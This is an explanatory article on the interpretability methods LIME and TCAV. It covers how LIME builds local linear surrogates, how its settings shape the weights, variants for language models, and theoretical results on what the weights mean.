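# What LIME and concept activation vectors explain, and how far their numbers can be trusted

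## What kind of explanation do LIME and TCAV give?

LIME and TCAV are methods for explaining the output of machine-learning models. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which explains a single prediction by listing parts of the input, each with a weight for how far it pushed the prediction up or down. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors). Its score measures how often a concept chosen by a person, such as stripes, pushes a neural network towards a class, such as zebra.

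### Classifiers, linear models and black boxes

A classifier is a model that sorts inputs into classes by giving each input a score or probability for every class and predicting the class with the highest number. An explanation concerns one of these numbers at a time. When Ribeiro and colleagues ran Google's image classifier Inception on one photograph, it gave 0.32 for electric guitar, 0.24 for acoustic guitar and 0.21 for Labrador.

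Linear models are the easiest to follow. A linear model multiplies each input by a fixed number, its coefficient, and adds up the results. Suppose a made-up model scores flu as 0.1 + 0.4 × sneezing + 0.3 × headache − 0.2 × no fatigue, where each item counts as 1 if it applies to the patient and 0 if it does not. A patient with all three gets 0.6. The coefficients are part of the model's own calculation, so they show exactly how each item affects the score. Sneezing adds 0.4 for every patient, whatever else the patient has, while a lack of fatigue subtracts 0.2 and so counts as evidence against flu. But Ribeiro and colleagues point out that no user can take in a model with hundreds or thousands of contributing features, even if every weight can be inspected.

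A neural network passes its input through a series of layers, each of which computes a new list of numbers from the list it receives. The numbers that a layer produces for a given input are its activations. A layer 28 units wide and 28 high with 256 channels produces about 200,000 of them. A gradient records how fast an output changes when each of the numbers feeding into it changes slightly. If raising one activation by 0.01 raises the network's score for "zebra" by 0.02, the gradient's entry for that activation is 2. An analyst can take the gradient with respect to the image's pixels or the activations of any layer.

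Large models are called black boxes because people can observe their outputs without understanding how the models produced them. Sometimes the owner keeps a model's internals secret. More often the internals are available but don't help, because they are only more numbers. A random forest pools the votes of many decision trees, and a person could trace any one tree by hand, but hardly a thousand of them. Interactions between inputs make a model even harder to follow. *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) gives the example "This is not bad", which is positive only because "not" and "bad" appear together. No short list of rules could cover a whole vocabulary and its combinations. Readers also differ in how many rules they will tolerate. The paper cites one case where 41 rules were considered overwhelming and another where a user patiently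 analysed 29,050.

Accuracy alone is not enough to judge a model, because it measures only what the model predicts. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) separates this from how the model arrives at its predictions. A classifier can recognise cars by the highway behind them and do well as long as the test pictures show highways. A pattern like this, which predicts the label in the training data but not where the model will be used, is called a shortcut.

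Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME to examine a classifier that told newsgroup messages about Christianity from messages about atheism. The classifier was right on 94% of messages held back from training. But LIME's explanation of one prediction gave weight to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. On a new set of web pages, half about each subject, the classifier's accuracy fell to 57.3%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

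### Explaining a finished model

Developers can make a model that people can follow by using only simple models from the start, or they can train whatever works best and explain it afterward. The second approach is called post hoc explanation, and it includes both LIME and TCAV. Kim and colleagues argue that a restriction to simple models may be a burden for users who already have an accurate model in service. Ribeiro and colleagues argue more generally that the restriction reduces accuracy and flexibility. But they concede that a black box may be unacceptable or even illegal where law or ethics demands an exact explanation, and that a simple model may be the better choice where it is just as accurate with a few well-chosen features.

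LIME and TCAV explain a model after it has been trained, so their explanations are separate from the model. A LIME weight or a TCAV score can therefore describe the classifier inaccurately. The coefficients of the flu model above cannot be inaccurate in this way, because they are part of the model.

LIME explains one prediction at a time. It fits a small linear model, called the surrogate model, to the classifier's outputs for altered copies of a single input. It works locally because a model too complicated to describe as a whole may still behave simply near one input. The explanation may not hold for other inputs, and Ribeiro and colleagues warn that explanations of different predictions may be inconsistent with one another, since a flexible model can use the same feature differently depending on the other features.

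Kim and colleagues argue for explaining a whole class rather than single images. They give the example of saliency maps, which show how much each pixel matters to the classification of one image. The ears may be brighter in the map for one cat than in the map for another. To judge how important ears are to the class "cat", a person would have to look through the maps one by one and form an impression. TCAV instead computes the proportion of the class's images for which a small step towards the concept would raise the class score. This proportion does not show whether a particular image is one of those images.

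The two methods also explain models in different terms. LIME's interpretable features are pieces of the input, such as words or patches of an image. Kim and colleagues object that the features most models operate on, such as pixel values, do not match the concepts people think in. They describe the model's state as a point in a vector space whose axes are input features and activations, and human understanding as another space whose axes are concepts. An interpretation is then a function from the first space to the second. In TCAV, the user defines each concept with a set of examples. In one test, 30 pictures per concept from an image search engine were enough to show that arms mattered more to a network's "dumbbell" class than the other concepts tested.

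Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that if a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", no selection of patches can explain the label, because the tone is everywhere in the picture. A TCAV user could collect sepia photographs and test for the concept directly, but somebody would have to think of sepia first, because TCAV tests only the concepts that people propose.

LIME and TCAV also need different access to the model. LIME needs only to submit inputs and read the outputs, so it is "model-agnostic", meaning it works with any classifier. TCAV addresses the problem that people cannot read a network's internal state. It needs the activations of a chosen layer and the gradient of the class score with respect to them, but it does not change or retrain the network. An outside auditor who can only send queries to a company's model could therefore run LIME on it, but not TCAV.

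### Numbers in place of rules, texts or pictures

Vilone and Longo (2021), in *Classification of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods through Their Output Formats*, grouped the methods from more than 200 articles by whether their explanations are numerical, rules, textual, visual or mixed. A rule might be that a person from the USA aged 29 to 37 earns more than 50,000. A textual explanation might be a sentence saying that a model identified a bird by its eye and beak, and a visual explanation might be a heat map laid over the photograph. A numerical explanation is a value, or a list or table of values, showing which inputs or features affect the prediction most.

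They classify concept activation vectors, which TCAV is built on, as numerical explanations and LIME as mixed. This is a little odd, because they count SHAP as numerical, and SHAP is a close relative of LIME that also approximates a model by a linear combination of features. The difference seems to lie mostly in how the results are displayed. Ribeiro and colleagues define explaining a prediction as presenting "textual or visual artifacts", and they show their results as coloured words, bar charts and cut-out patches of photographs. But each display is based on a list of coefficients, and in that sense LIME's explanations are numerical too.

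More recent classifications have not settled this question. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Techniques for Interpretation of Food Models* (2025) keeps nearly the same formats. *A three-Level Framework for LLM-Enhanced eXplainable AI* (2025) defines numerical explanations by the contribution of each input variable and puts simplified models built on top of a black box in a separate category. LIME would fit either category.

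Calling LIME and TCAV explanations "numerical" describes their form and does not guarantee that they are correct. It also doesn't make their numbers comparable, because a LIME weight of 0.8 is a coefficient in a surrogate model, while a TCAV score of 0.8 is a proportion of images. Vilone and Longo add that many people find numbers dull and hard to understand, even though they are compact.

### What the methods were meant to achieve

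Ribeiro and colleagues hoped LIME would give people good grounds for deciding whether to trust a single prediction enough to act on it, and whether to trust a model enough to deploy it. In their example of trusting a prediction, a doctor's software predicts that a patient has flu. LIME shows her that sneezing and headache counted for the prediction and the absence of fatigue counted against it, and she accepts or rejects the prediction using what she knows about flu. For trusting a model, they describe a data set in which the patient's ID number happened to correlate strongly with the diagnosis. That flaw is very hard to spot in the raw data or the predictions, but it would be obvious once an explanation listed the ID number among the reasons. They also hoped that people without training in machine learning could use these explanations to choose between models and improve them.

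Kim and colleagues wanted a test that people with little or no expertise could run on an already trained network, for any concept, and that would give a single number for a whole class. They used TCAV to look for sensitivity to gender and race in image classifiers that had never been trained on those categories. They also tried it on a model that grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from photographs of the retina. The model often graded mild cases as moderate, and for the mild class TCAV gave a fairly high score to a type of aneurysm that doctors associate with a higher grade. The doctor they consulted said she would like to tell the model to give that sign less importance. Kim and colleagues claimed only that TCAV was a useful technique in an analyst's toolbox.

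### Fidelity, faithfulness and stability

The numbers in an explanation can be right in three senses. Local fidelity is how closely the surrogate's outputs match the model's on the altered copies of the input, with the copies most similar to the original counting most. This applies only to LIME, because TCAV has no surrogate. Faithfulness is whether an explanation correctly reports what the model relies on. Stability is whether repeating the analysis on the same model and input gives the same explanation.

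The literature does not always distinguish faithfulness from fidelity. Ribeiro and colleagues call an explanation "locally faithful" when it corresponds to the model's behaviour near the input, and LIME pursues this by minimising the mismatch between the explanation and the model on altered copies of the input, which is local fidelity. They acknowledge that an explanation can seldom be completely faithful unless it is a complete description of the model. TCAV's procedure includes a test of stability. Kim and colleagues repeat the training behind each score, typically 500 times, with different random images for comparison, and discard concepts whose scores do not differ reliably from 0.5. This guards against accidents of sampling but would not catch an error that recurs in every run.

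Suppose a bank's model uses only an applicant's address to predict the probability of repaying a loan, giving 0.8 for the north of a town and 0.3 for the south. An analyst wants to explain the 0.8 for one northern applicant, using a single interpretable feature, "high income". To switch the feature off, the analyst's software swaps in the record of a poorer applicant. All the poorer applicants live in the south, so the score drops to 0.3 every time. The resulting surrogate, 0.3 + 0.5 × high income, matches the model on every sample, so its local fidelity is perfect. Its stability is also perfect, because a hundred repetitions give the same 0.5. Yet the explanation is wrong, because the model does not use income. The analyst could have discovered this by lowering the applicant's income without changing the address, since the score would have stayed at 0.8.

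## How does LIME turn one prediction into a list of weights?

Suppose a sentiment model gives the review "not bad" a 0.8 probability of being positive. To find out how much each word contributed, LIME gives the model versions of the review with words missing. Suppose "not" alone gets 0.4, "bad" alone gets 0.1 and the empty text gets 0.5. LIME then fits a linear formula to the four scores, and the formula's coefficients are the LIME weights. For longer texts, LIME tries only a random selection of versions, because a text of 20 different words already has about a million.

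### What it means to remove a feature

LIME first represents the input as a list of interpretable features, all set to 1. For example, "Not bad" becomes (1, 1), with one position per word. LIME then represents each perturbed sample both as a list of ones and zeros, z′, which goes to the surrogate model, and as a text, picture or table row, z, which goes to the black-box model. How LIME converts z′ to z depends on the kind of data.

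In a text, a zero means that the word has been removed. According to the LIME package's documentation, the default is to delete every occurrence of the word, so "good" is one feature even if it appears ten times. With another setting, each position is its own feature and a placeholder replaces the missing word. The documentation recommends this setting only for classifiers that use word order. The default made sense when many text classifiers simply counted words, but the networks behind today's language models use word order, so it is a doubtful choice for most of them.

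For a photograph, LIME uses patches of similar neighbouring pixels, called superpixels. By default, the software draws them with quickshift, an algorithm that groups pixels by colour and position. Ribeiro and colleagues greyed out the patches that were off, but the software by default fills each one with its own average colour. This milder change leaves a patch of plain blue sky looking the same, so its LIME weight will be close to zero even if the model relies on the sky.

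Tables need an extra step because a value such as age can't be switched on or off. The software cuts each numerical column at its quartiles, giving four ranges that each hold about a quarter of the training data. If the boundaries for age were 28, 37 and 48, a 34-year-old would get the interpretable feature "age between 28 and 37". A perturbed sample gets a 1 for this feature if its age is in that range and a 0 otherwise. The LIME weight therefore compares being in the range with being outside it, and doesn't show how the prediction would change if this person were a year older. For a column of categories, such as occupation, the feature is 1 when the sample has the same category as the original.

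The model still needs an actual age for each sample. Sokol, Santos-Rodriguez and colleagues (2019), in *bLIMEy*, explain that LIME draws this age at random from a bell curve fitted to the range and cut off at its boundaries. The same z′ can therefore stand for many different rows, a source of randomness that is absent when LIME explains predictions on text or images.

### Drawing the samples and weighting them

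To explain a prediction about a text, LIME creates samples by deleting words from the text at random (Mardaoui and Garreau, 2021, *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*). For each sample, it picks a number between 1 and the number of distinct words in the text, with every number equally likely, and deletes that many of those words. On average, a sample loses about half its words. LIME then sends each sample to the model and records the score for the class it is explaining.

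These queries take up most of LIME's computing time. When Ribeiro and colleagues published LIME in 2016, it took under three seconds on a laptop to explain one prediction of a 1,000-tree random forest using 5,000 samples, and about ten minutes to explain one prediction of the Inception image network. The size of the training data did not affect these times.

A sample that has lost nearly everything reveals little about the model's behaviour near the original input, so LIME gives it less influence on the fit. Ribeiro and colleagues compute each sample's weight with an exponential kernel:

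$$\pi_x(z) = \exp\left(-\frac{D(x,z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

Here x is the original input, z is the perturbed sample, D(x, z) is the distance between them and σ is the kernel width. The sample weight is 1 at distance zero and falls towards 0 as the distance grows, more quickly when σ is small. These sample weights are settings of the analysis, separate from the LIME weights it produces.

The software uses 2σ² in place of σ² in the formula. For text, it uses the cosine distance, which depends on the angle between two lists of numbers. Mardaoui and Garreau show that a sample's weight then depends only on the share of distinct words deleted. At the default width, the weight is 0.50 for a text that has lost half its distinct words, about 0.02 for one that has lost nine tenths, and 0.0003 for the empty text.

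For tables, the default kernel is much flatter, so the fit is only loosely local. The distance is the square root of the number of features that are off, and the default width is 0.75 times the square root of the number of columns. A row that differs from the original in every column therefore still gets a weight of about 0.41, however many columns there are. Each numerical feature has only about a one-in-four chance of staying on, so a typical sample differs in three quarters of its columns and gets a weight of 0.51.

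Mardaoui and Garreau know of no principled way to choose the width. In one of their examples, a word's LIME weight was negative at a small width and positive at a larger one.

### Fitting the surrogate

Ribeiro and colleagues define the explanation as the solution to a minimisation problem:

$$\xi(x) = \underset{g \in G}{\arg\min}\; \mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g)$$

The explanation ξ(x) is the surrogate g that minimizes 𝓛(f, g, π_x) + Ω(g) among a family G of simple models, usually linear ones. Here f is the black-box model's score for the class, and π_x holds the sample weights. The loss 𝓛 measures how badly the surrogate matches the model, and Ω(g) measures how complicated the surrogate is. Including Ω keeps the explanation short enough to read.

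The loss is a weighted sum of squared errors:

$$\mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) = \sum_{z, z' \in \mathcal{Z}} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z')\bigr)^2$$

𝒵 is the set of perturbed samples. For each sample, LIME squares the difference between the model's score f(z) and the surrogate's output g(z′), then multiplies the result by the sample's weight. For a linear surrogate, g(z′) is the intercept plus the coefficients of all the features that are on.

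Ribeiro and colleagues limit complexity by setting Ω to zero if the surrogate has at most K non-zero coefficients and to infinity if it has more. Trying every possible set of K features to find the best surrogate would take too long, so they use an approximation in two stages. First, they use the lasso, a form of regression that penalises large coefficients and sets many to exactly zero, and relax the penalty until K features have non-zero coefficients. Then they discard the lasso's coefficients and fit new ones for those K features by weighted least squares, without the penalty.

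The software doesn't follow this procedure exactly. If the user asks for six features or fewer, it adds them one at a time. For more than six, it fits all the features at once and keeps those with the largest coefficients. It then fits the final model by ridge regression, which is least squares with a mild penalty on large coefficients. Mardaoui and Garreau calculate that the penalty has little effect with 5,000 samples and a few dozen words.

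| Default setting | Text | Images | Tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretable feature | A distinct word | A superpixel | A category or a quartile range |
| Switched off | Word deleted everywhere | Patch in its average colour | Another category or range |
| Distance | Cosine, multiplied by 100 | Cosine | Euclidean |
| Kernel width | 25 | 0.25 | 0.75 × √(number of columns) |
| Perturbed samples | 5,000 | 1,000 | 5,000 |
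| Features in the explanation | 10 | Up to 100,000, in effect all | 10 |

Along with the LIME weights, the software returns the intercept, the surrogate's prediction for the original input, and an R-squared that measures local fidelity. R-squared is 1 if the surrogate reproduces the model's score on every sample, and 0 if it does no better than predicting the average score each time. Both the errors and the average use the sample weights.

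### Working through "not bad"

Give the full review a sample weight of 1, each one-word version 0.5 and the empty text 0.1. Weighted least squares then produces this surrogate:

score = −0.03 + 0.54 × "not" + 0.24 × "bad"

| Text | Model | Sample weight | Surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| "not bad" | 0.8 | 1 | 0.75 |
| "not" | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.51 |
| "bad" | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.21 |
| (empty) | 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.03 |

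The surrogate is close on the full review, about 0.1 too high on the single words, and far off on the empty text, where it predicts a negative probability. But the empty text has little weight, so R-squared is still about 0.75.

With equal weights for all four texts, the coefficients become 0.30 for "not" and 0 for "bad", the intercept becomes 0.30, and R-squared drops to 0.36. The model and its four scores are unchanged, so the coefficient for "bad" fell from moderately positive to zero only because the analyst weighted the samples differently.

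Neither surrogate describes the model properly, and no choice of linear coefficients could. Adding "bad" to the empty text lowers the score from 0.5 to 0.1, while adding it to "not" raises the score from 0.4 to 0.8. The word's effect is −0.4 in one case and +0.4 in the other. A linear surrogate has a single number for "bad", whatever the other word is doing, and with equal weights that number is the average of the two effects, zero. An exact formula for this model is

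score = 0.5 − 0.1 × "not" − 0.4 × "bad" + 0.8 × "not" × "bad"

The last term is the interaction between the two words. It applies only when both are present and is larger than either word's separate effect, but LIME's surrogate has no such term.

A high R-squared would not rule this problem out. Under the software's default kernel, the single words each get a sample weight of 0.50 and the empty text gets 0.0003. If each text is still included once, the fit gives coefficients of 0.70 for "not" and 0.40 for "bad", an intercept of −0.30, and an R-squared above 0.99. The surrogate matches the other three texts almost perfectly but misses the empty text by 0.8. The interaction is just as strong as before, but the empty text, the only sample that could have shown it, has almost no influence on the fit.

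The weights also depend on how often LIME draws each text, because every repeat counts in the fit. In a real run on this review, about half of the 5,000 samples would be the empty text, and the full review would appear only once, so the software's weights would differ from all three sets above.

### Choosing cases that represent the whole model

Few people will read thousands of explanations, so Ribeiro and colleagues added SP-LIME (SP for "submodular pick"), which selects a small set of cases for the user to inspect. The user sets a budget B, the number of explanations they are willing to read.

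SP-LIME first runs LIME on every candidate case and puts the results in a table W, with a row for each case and a column for each interpretable feature. The entry W_ij is the size of feature j's LIME weight in case i, without its sign. Each feature then gets an overall importance I_j, the square root of its column total. The square root keeps a few very common words from dominating, since a word with four times the total weight of another counts only twice as much. The value of a set of cases V is its coverage:

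$$c(V, W, I) = \sum_{j} \mathbb{1}\left[\exists\, i \in V : W_{ij} > 0\right] I_j$$

The bracket equals 1 if feature j appears in at least one chosen explanation and 0 otherwise, so coverage is the total importance of the features the person will see. Coverage counts each feature's importance only once, even if the feature appears in several chosen explanations.

Ribeiro and colleagues illustrate this with five documents and five words. Once the second document has been chosen, the third adds no new words. The fifth is a better choice because all its words are new. Together, the second and fifth documents cover every word but one.

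Finding the best possible set is computationally intractable in general, so SP-LIME builds one greedily, adding at each step the case that increases coverage the most. Coverage is submodular, meaning that a case adds less the more cases are already in the set. Because of this, the greedy method always reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible coverage.

By default the software samples 1,000 candidates and returns five. Each explanation takes 5,000 queries to the model, so the total is five million, which requires little computation for a small random forest but a great deal for a large network. Images are harder to handle because a patch in one photograph has no counterpart in the next. The importance score would need something comparable across pictures, such as colour histograms, and Ribeiro and colleagues left that for later work.

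In the LIME paper's experiments, people did better with cases chosen by SP-LIME than with random ones. But W drops the signs of the weights, so the formula treats a word that counts for a class in one document and against it in another as one consistent feature. Once the first document is in the set, adding the second doesn't raise the score for that word, though a user might need to see the contrast.

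### Swapping the parts

Sokol and colleagues argue that LIME is one combination of interchangeable parts, though people too often treat it as the only way to build a local surrogate. Their framework, bLIMEy ("build LIME yourself"), has three modules: the interpretable representation, the sampling of data around the input, and the generation of the explanation from those samples. The choices are not fully independent. Image samples have to be made by switching patches on and off, because random grids of pixels would be meaningless. For a table, the analyst can sample real rows first and convert them to ranges afterwards, which avoids having to draw an age at random from within its range. But then the samples have to stay close to the original row and include some that the model scores differently, or the surrogate has nothing to learn from.

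The surrogate need not be linear either. Sokol and colleagues tested a decision tree, which splits the samples by yes-or-no conditions, on an artificial data set of two interlocking crescents. Near the point they chose, the boundary between the classes was too complicated for a linear surrogate, which misclassified part of one crescent. The tree followed the boundary closely and gave the rule that the point belongs to the blue class if its horizontal value is at most 0.265 or its vertical value is above 0.609. A tree would also handle "not bad" without error, because it could split first on "not" and then on "bad", giving each of the four texts its own score. The user would get conditions instead of one weight per word, and with many features the tree could become hard to read.

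In *MeLIME*, Botari, Hvilshøj and colleagues (2020) changed LIME's sampling so that the samples resemble the training data. They trained a network to take a point's two coordinates and predict the length of a spiral up to that point. At the point they examined, the spiral runs horizontally, so the horizontal coordinate should matter most. LIME gave the vertical coordinate high importance because many of its samples lay off the spiral, where the network had no training data. With samples drawn from near the spiral, a linear surrogate ranked the horizontal coordinate first.

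*Which LIME should I trust?* (Knab, Marton and colleagues, 2025) sorts nearly fifty such variants by the step of LIME each one changes. About half came without public code, and many of the papers compared their variant only with standard LIME, so it is hard to tell which changes are worth adopting.

### When the model generates text

LIME can run unchanged on a language model that acts as a classifier, though it takes more computation. *LAMP* (2025) includes LIME as a comparison method, using 50 perturbed texts per case instead of 5,000. Each perturbed text loses between 10% and 30% of its words on average, and the language model returns a class probability. Fifty samples are enough for a short text, but a text of more than 50 words has more coefficients than samples, so ordinary least squares has no unique solution.

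Deleting words also produces broken language. In *LIME-LLM*, Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues (2026) give the example of "The movie was bad" shrinking to "movie bad". A classifier trained on ordinary sentences may score such fragments erratically, and LIME then fits the surrogate to those scores. Their method uses a language model to fill the gaps while leaving the remaining words unchanged. The model generates 20 texts per case, half with instructions to preserve the classifier's predicted label and half with instructions to push the prediction towards a different label. A word's LIME weight then depends partly on the language model's replacements.

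Mihaila and colleagues tested LIME-LLM on 150 texts by checking whether the words with the highest weights were the ones people had marked as important. The score is the chance that a marked word ranks above an unmarked one, so guessing gives 0.5. LIME-LLM scored 0.68 on sentiment and 0.60 on judging whether sentences are grammatical. The reported gains over standard LIME are 34% and 135%, which puts standard LIME at about 0.51 and 0.25.

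The 0.25 is suspicious because random weights would give 0.5. A score that low means LIME ranked the words in nearly reverse order, which would happen if somebody had scored the weights for the wrong class. Mihaila and colleagues also give LIME's default kernel width as 0.75, whereas the documentation gives 25 for text. If they ran the text explainer at 0.75, a 20-word sentence with one word removed would have a sample weight of only about 0.003. Filling the gaps may well help, but this comparison is weak evidence of how much.

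A model that writes a summary or an answer poses a more basic problem, because its output is text and least squares needs a number. Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, solve this with what they call a scalarizer, a function that turns each output into a number. If the model's probabilities are available, they take the original output and compute how likely the model would be to write it again from the altered input:

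$$S(x) = \frac{1}{\ell}\sum_{t=1}^{\ell} \log p\left(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x\right)$$

Here x is the altered input, y is the original output and ℓ is the number of tokens in y. Tokens are the words or pieces of words that the model generates one at a time. Each term is the logarithm of the probability of one token, given the altered input and the output tokens before it. If removing a sentence from the input makes the original output much less likely, that sentence gets a high weight.

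Many commercial models return only text. For those, Monteiro Paes and colleagues have the model write a new output from each altered input and measure how similar it is to the original output. One of their measures compares the two texts as lists of numbers that represent their meaning. Another uses a separate model to judge whether the original output implies the new one. The choice of measure can matter because changing a date from 1998 to 1989 would probably leave two answers very similar by the first measure, even though they contradict each other. In their tests, some of the text-only measures gave explanations close to those based on the model's own probabilities, depending on the model and the task.

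Thousands of queries per explanation would be impractical, so a variant called C-LIME sets the number of samples in proportion to the number of features. At ten samples per feature, for example, a document split into 30 sentences needs 300 queries. Each sample changes only a few features, so it stays closer to the original than LIME's typical half-deleted text. The user can start with sentences as features, then break the most important ones into phrases or words. In one news summary, this method traced the word "motorway" back to "M54", the name of a British motorway, in the source article. On summarisation and question answering, the framework that includes C-LIME gave more locally faithful explanations than the alternatives tested, although the models had at most 20 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

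Later work also uses larger features. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) uses LIME as a baseline and applies it to whole sentences rather than pieces of words, on the grounds that deleting fragments damages the grammar and adds noise. The resulting explanation is coarser, and can identify an important sentence but not the word in it that mattered.

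*Explaining Large Language Models with gSMILE* (2025) keeps individual words as features but fits the surrogate to how far each altered prompt moves the distribution of outputs from the original. It measures this with the Wasserstein distance, roughly the smallest possible total of probability moved multiplied by the distance it moves. Because a distance has no direction, the weights can show that a word changed the answer a great deal, but not whether it made the answer more or less favourable, which a LIME weight for "positive review" would show.

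*RoPE-LIME* (2026) avoids repeated queries to an expensive closed model by having it generate its output only once. A smaller open model then computes how the likelihood of that fixed text changes as parts of the prompt are removed, and a weighted linear surrogate is fitted to those changes. This is much cheaper, but the weights describe how the prompt affects the small model. If the large model wrote a sentence because of one fact and the small model assigns it a high likelihood because of another, the explanation will highlight the wrong fact, and a good fit to the small model will not reveal the mistake.

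## What does a LIME weight mean?

A LIME weight is a linear fit's estimate of how much a feature's presence changes the model's output, averaged over the perturbed samples. It therefore depends on how LIME removes features and how much each sample counts in the fit. Suppose LIME gives the word "prize" a weight of 0.15 when explaining a spam filter's prediction. Among copies of the message with random words removed, those that kept "prize" scored about 0.15 higher on average than those that lost it, after the fit adjusted for the other words. Deleting only "prize" from the full message might change the score by much more or much less, because most of the copies are missing other words too.

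### A difference between two averages

As the number of samples grows, LIME's weights settle around fixed values. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, worked out these values for the software's default treatment of numerical tables. Their result covers any model with bounded outputs, as long as the explained row lies within the range of the training data and LIME keeps all the features. Their formula is equivalent to a simple difference:

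$$\beta_j = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[f(x) \mid x_j \in R_j\right] - \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[f(x) \mid x_j \notin R_j\right]$$

Here β_j is the LIME weight of feature j, f(x) is the model's score for a sampled row x, R_j is the range that contains the original row's value, and 𝔼_π is an average that uses the kernel's sample weights. For the 34-year-old in the earlier example, β_j is the average score of samples aged 28 to 37 minus the average score of the rest.

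A regression on many features reduces to this comparison because LIME draws each column independently and the kernel also treats the columns separately. The samples inside and outside the range therefore have the same mix of values in every other column, apart from chance differences.

If the model ignores a feature, the two averages are equal and the weight is zero, up to sampling noise. Garreau and von Luxburg confirmed this with a model of wine quality that ignored the last six columns of its table. Default LIME would therefore avoid the mistake in the earlier example of the bank that looks only at addresses, because it would draw incomes and addresses separately and give income a weight of zero. But drawing features separately also produces rows that could not exist, such as a 19-year-old with 30 years in the same job, and the model's scores for those rows are included in the averages.

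The formula also implies that the explanation of a sum of two models is the sum of their explanations. So if a random forest averages its trees' outputs, its LIME weights are the averages of the trees' LIME weights.

### Linear models and a worked example

A linear model is a good test for LIME because its coefficients are known. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Explaining the Explainer*, had earlier analysed this case for a slightly simplified version of tabular LIME. In simplified form, their result is

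$$\beta_j = a_j \times (m_{\text{in}} - m_{\text{out}})$$

where a_j is the model's coefficient for feature j, m_in is the feature's average value among samples inside the range, and m_out is its average among samples outside it. Both averages use the kernel's sample weights. For a linear model, the coefficient is also the partial derivative, the rate at which the output changes when only that feature changes. LIME's weights are therefore proportional to the partial derivatives, but each feature has its own factor, which depends on the boundaries of its range and on the kernel width.

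These factors can differ a great deal. Garreau and von Luxburg tested the model 10x₁ − 10x₂ on data with eight other columns that the model did not use. LIME correctly gave those eight columns weights near zero, but it gave x₁ about 11.4 and x₂ about −4.1, although the model relies on both equally. They conclude that users should not read much into the size of LIME's coefficients.

The formula has the same form in the default software, except that the kernel width doesn't matter for linear models and m_out is the plain average of the other ranges' averages. Suppose a loan repayment model adds 0.005 to its score for every thousand of income. If the sampled incomes in the four ranges average 10, 20, 30 and 60 thousand, the LIME weights are as follows.

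| Applicant's income range (thousands) | Average sampled income | LIME weight for income |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 15 | 10 | −0.13 |
| 15 to 25 | 20 | −0.07 |
| 25 to 40 | 30 | 0 |
| Above 40 | 60 | +0.20 |

For an applicant in the top income range, the other three ranges average 20, so the weight is 0.005 × (60 − 20) = 0.20. For an applicant in the third range, which averages 30, the other three also average 30, so the weight is zero. The weights differ even though the model uses income in the same way for every applicant.

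### When a feature that matters gets a weight near zero

A zero weight does not prove that the model ignores a feature, as the third row of the table shows. The weight is zero whenever the average output is the same inside and outside the range. With a linear model, this tends to happen when the value lies in a middle range. Garreau and von Luxburg showed this with a linear model and values spread evenly between −10 and 10. With the default four ranges, LIME gave the features clearly non-zero weights. With five, the original values fell in the central range, which has the same average as the other four together, and all the weights dropped to nearly zero.

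The kernel width can have the same effect in the simplified version. For the model 10x₁ − 10x₂, Garreau and von Luxburg reduced the width from 1 to 0.53, and the second feature disappeared from the explanation while the first remained. With non-linear models, the width also matters in the default software. In their analysis of a model trained on wine data, one feature's weight changed sign as the width increased. Every weight shrinks to zero at very small widths, so they recommend large widths and consider the default satisfactory.

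Opposite effects can also cancel, as they did for the word "bad" in "not bad" when all four texts counted equally.

LIME can also make the reverse error and give a sizeable weight to a feature that makes no difference near the input. Garreau and von Luxburg trained a decision tree on a surface that was flat except for one bump, then used LIME to explain points far from the bump but within its range on the horizontal axis. Small moves from those points would not have changed the model's output, but the horizontal coordinate got a high weight because the samples in its range included those on the bump. The default kernel allows this because it counts how many features have left their ranges and ignores how far they have moved. Garreau and von Luxburg expect the problem to be less visible in tables with many columns, where such alignments are less common.

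### Text and images

For text, Mardaoui and Garreau found that when the kernel is very wide, a word's LIME weight is roughly proportional to the model's average output over samples containing that word, minus the typical average over samples containing some other word. Subtracting the average over all samples instead would be misleading, because a sample that contains any given word has usually had fewer words removed than samples in general.

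They checked this on models simple enough that the right weights are obvious. If a model outputs 1 when a certain word is present and 0 otherwise, LIME gives that word a weight of 1 and every other word 0. They also tried a model that outputs 1 if a review contains either "food" or both "about" and "everything". LIME gave all three words high weights and the rest weights near zero, with "food" highest because it is enough by itself.

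For a linear text model, a word's LIME weight is about 1.36 times the product of its coefficient and its TF-IDF value. TF-IDF is high for words that are frequent in the text but rare in the collection it comes from. The factor of 1.36 arises because TF-IDF values are rescaled to the length of the remaining text, so deleting some words raises the values of the others. The LIME weights are therefore in the right proportions but about a third too large.

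*What Does LIME Really See in Images?* (Garreau and Mardaoui, 2021) extended the theory to photographs. With a very wide kernel, the weight of a patch is the model's average output when the patch is visible minus its average output when the patch is hidden. A patch that looks like its replacement, such as the plain blue sky mentioned earlier, gets a weight near zero because hiding it barely changes the average.

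They tested a detector that outputs 1 if every pixel of a certain shape is lit and 0 otherwise, using handwritten digits with hidden patches painted black. If the shape lies within a single patch, that patch gets a weight of about 1. If the shape spreads over p patches, each gets about 1/2^(p−1), which is 0.5 for two patches and 0.125 for four. Yet hiding any one of those four patches would change the output from 1 to 0. The weight is small because a patch makes a difference only when the other three are visible, which happens in one sample out of eight.

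Garreau and Mardaoui also found that, for sufficiently smooth models, a patch's LIME weight is close to the sum of its pixels' integrated gradients. The integrated gradients method adds up a model's gradients along a path from a blank or neutral image to the real one. It needs access to the model's internals, so the agreement suggests LIME can sometimes recover similar information from outputs alone.

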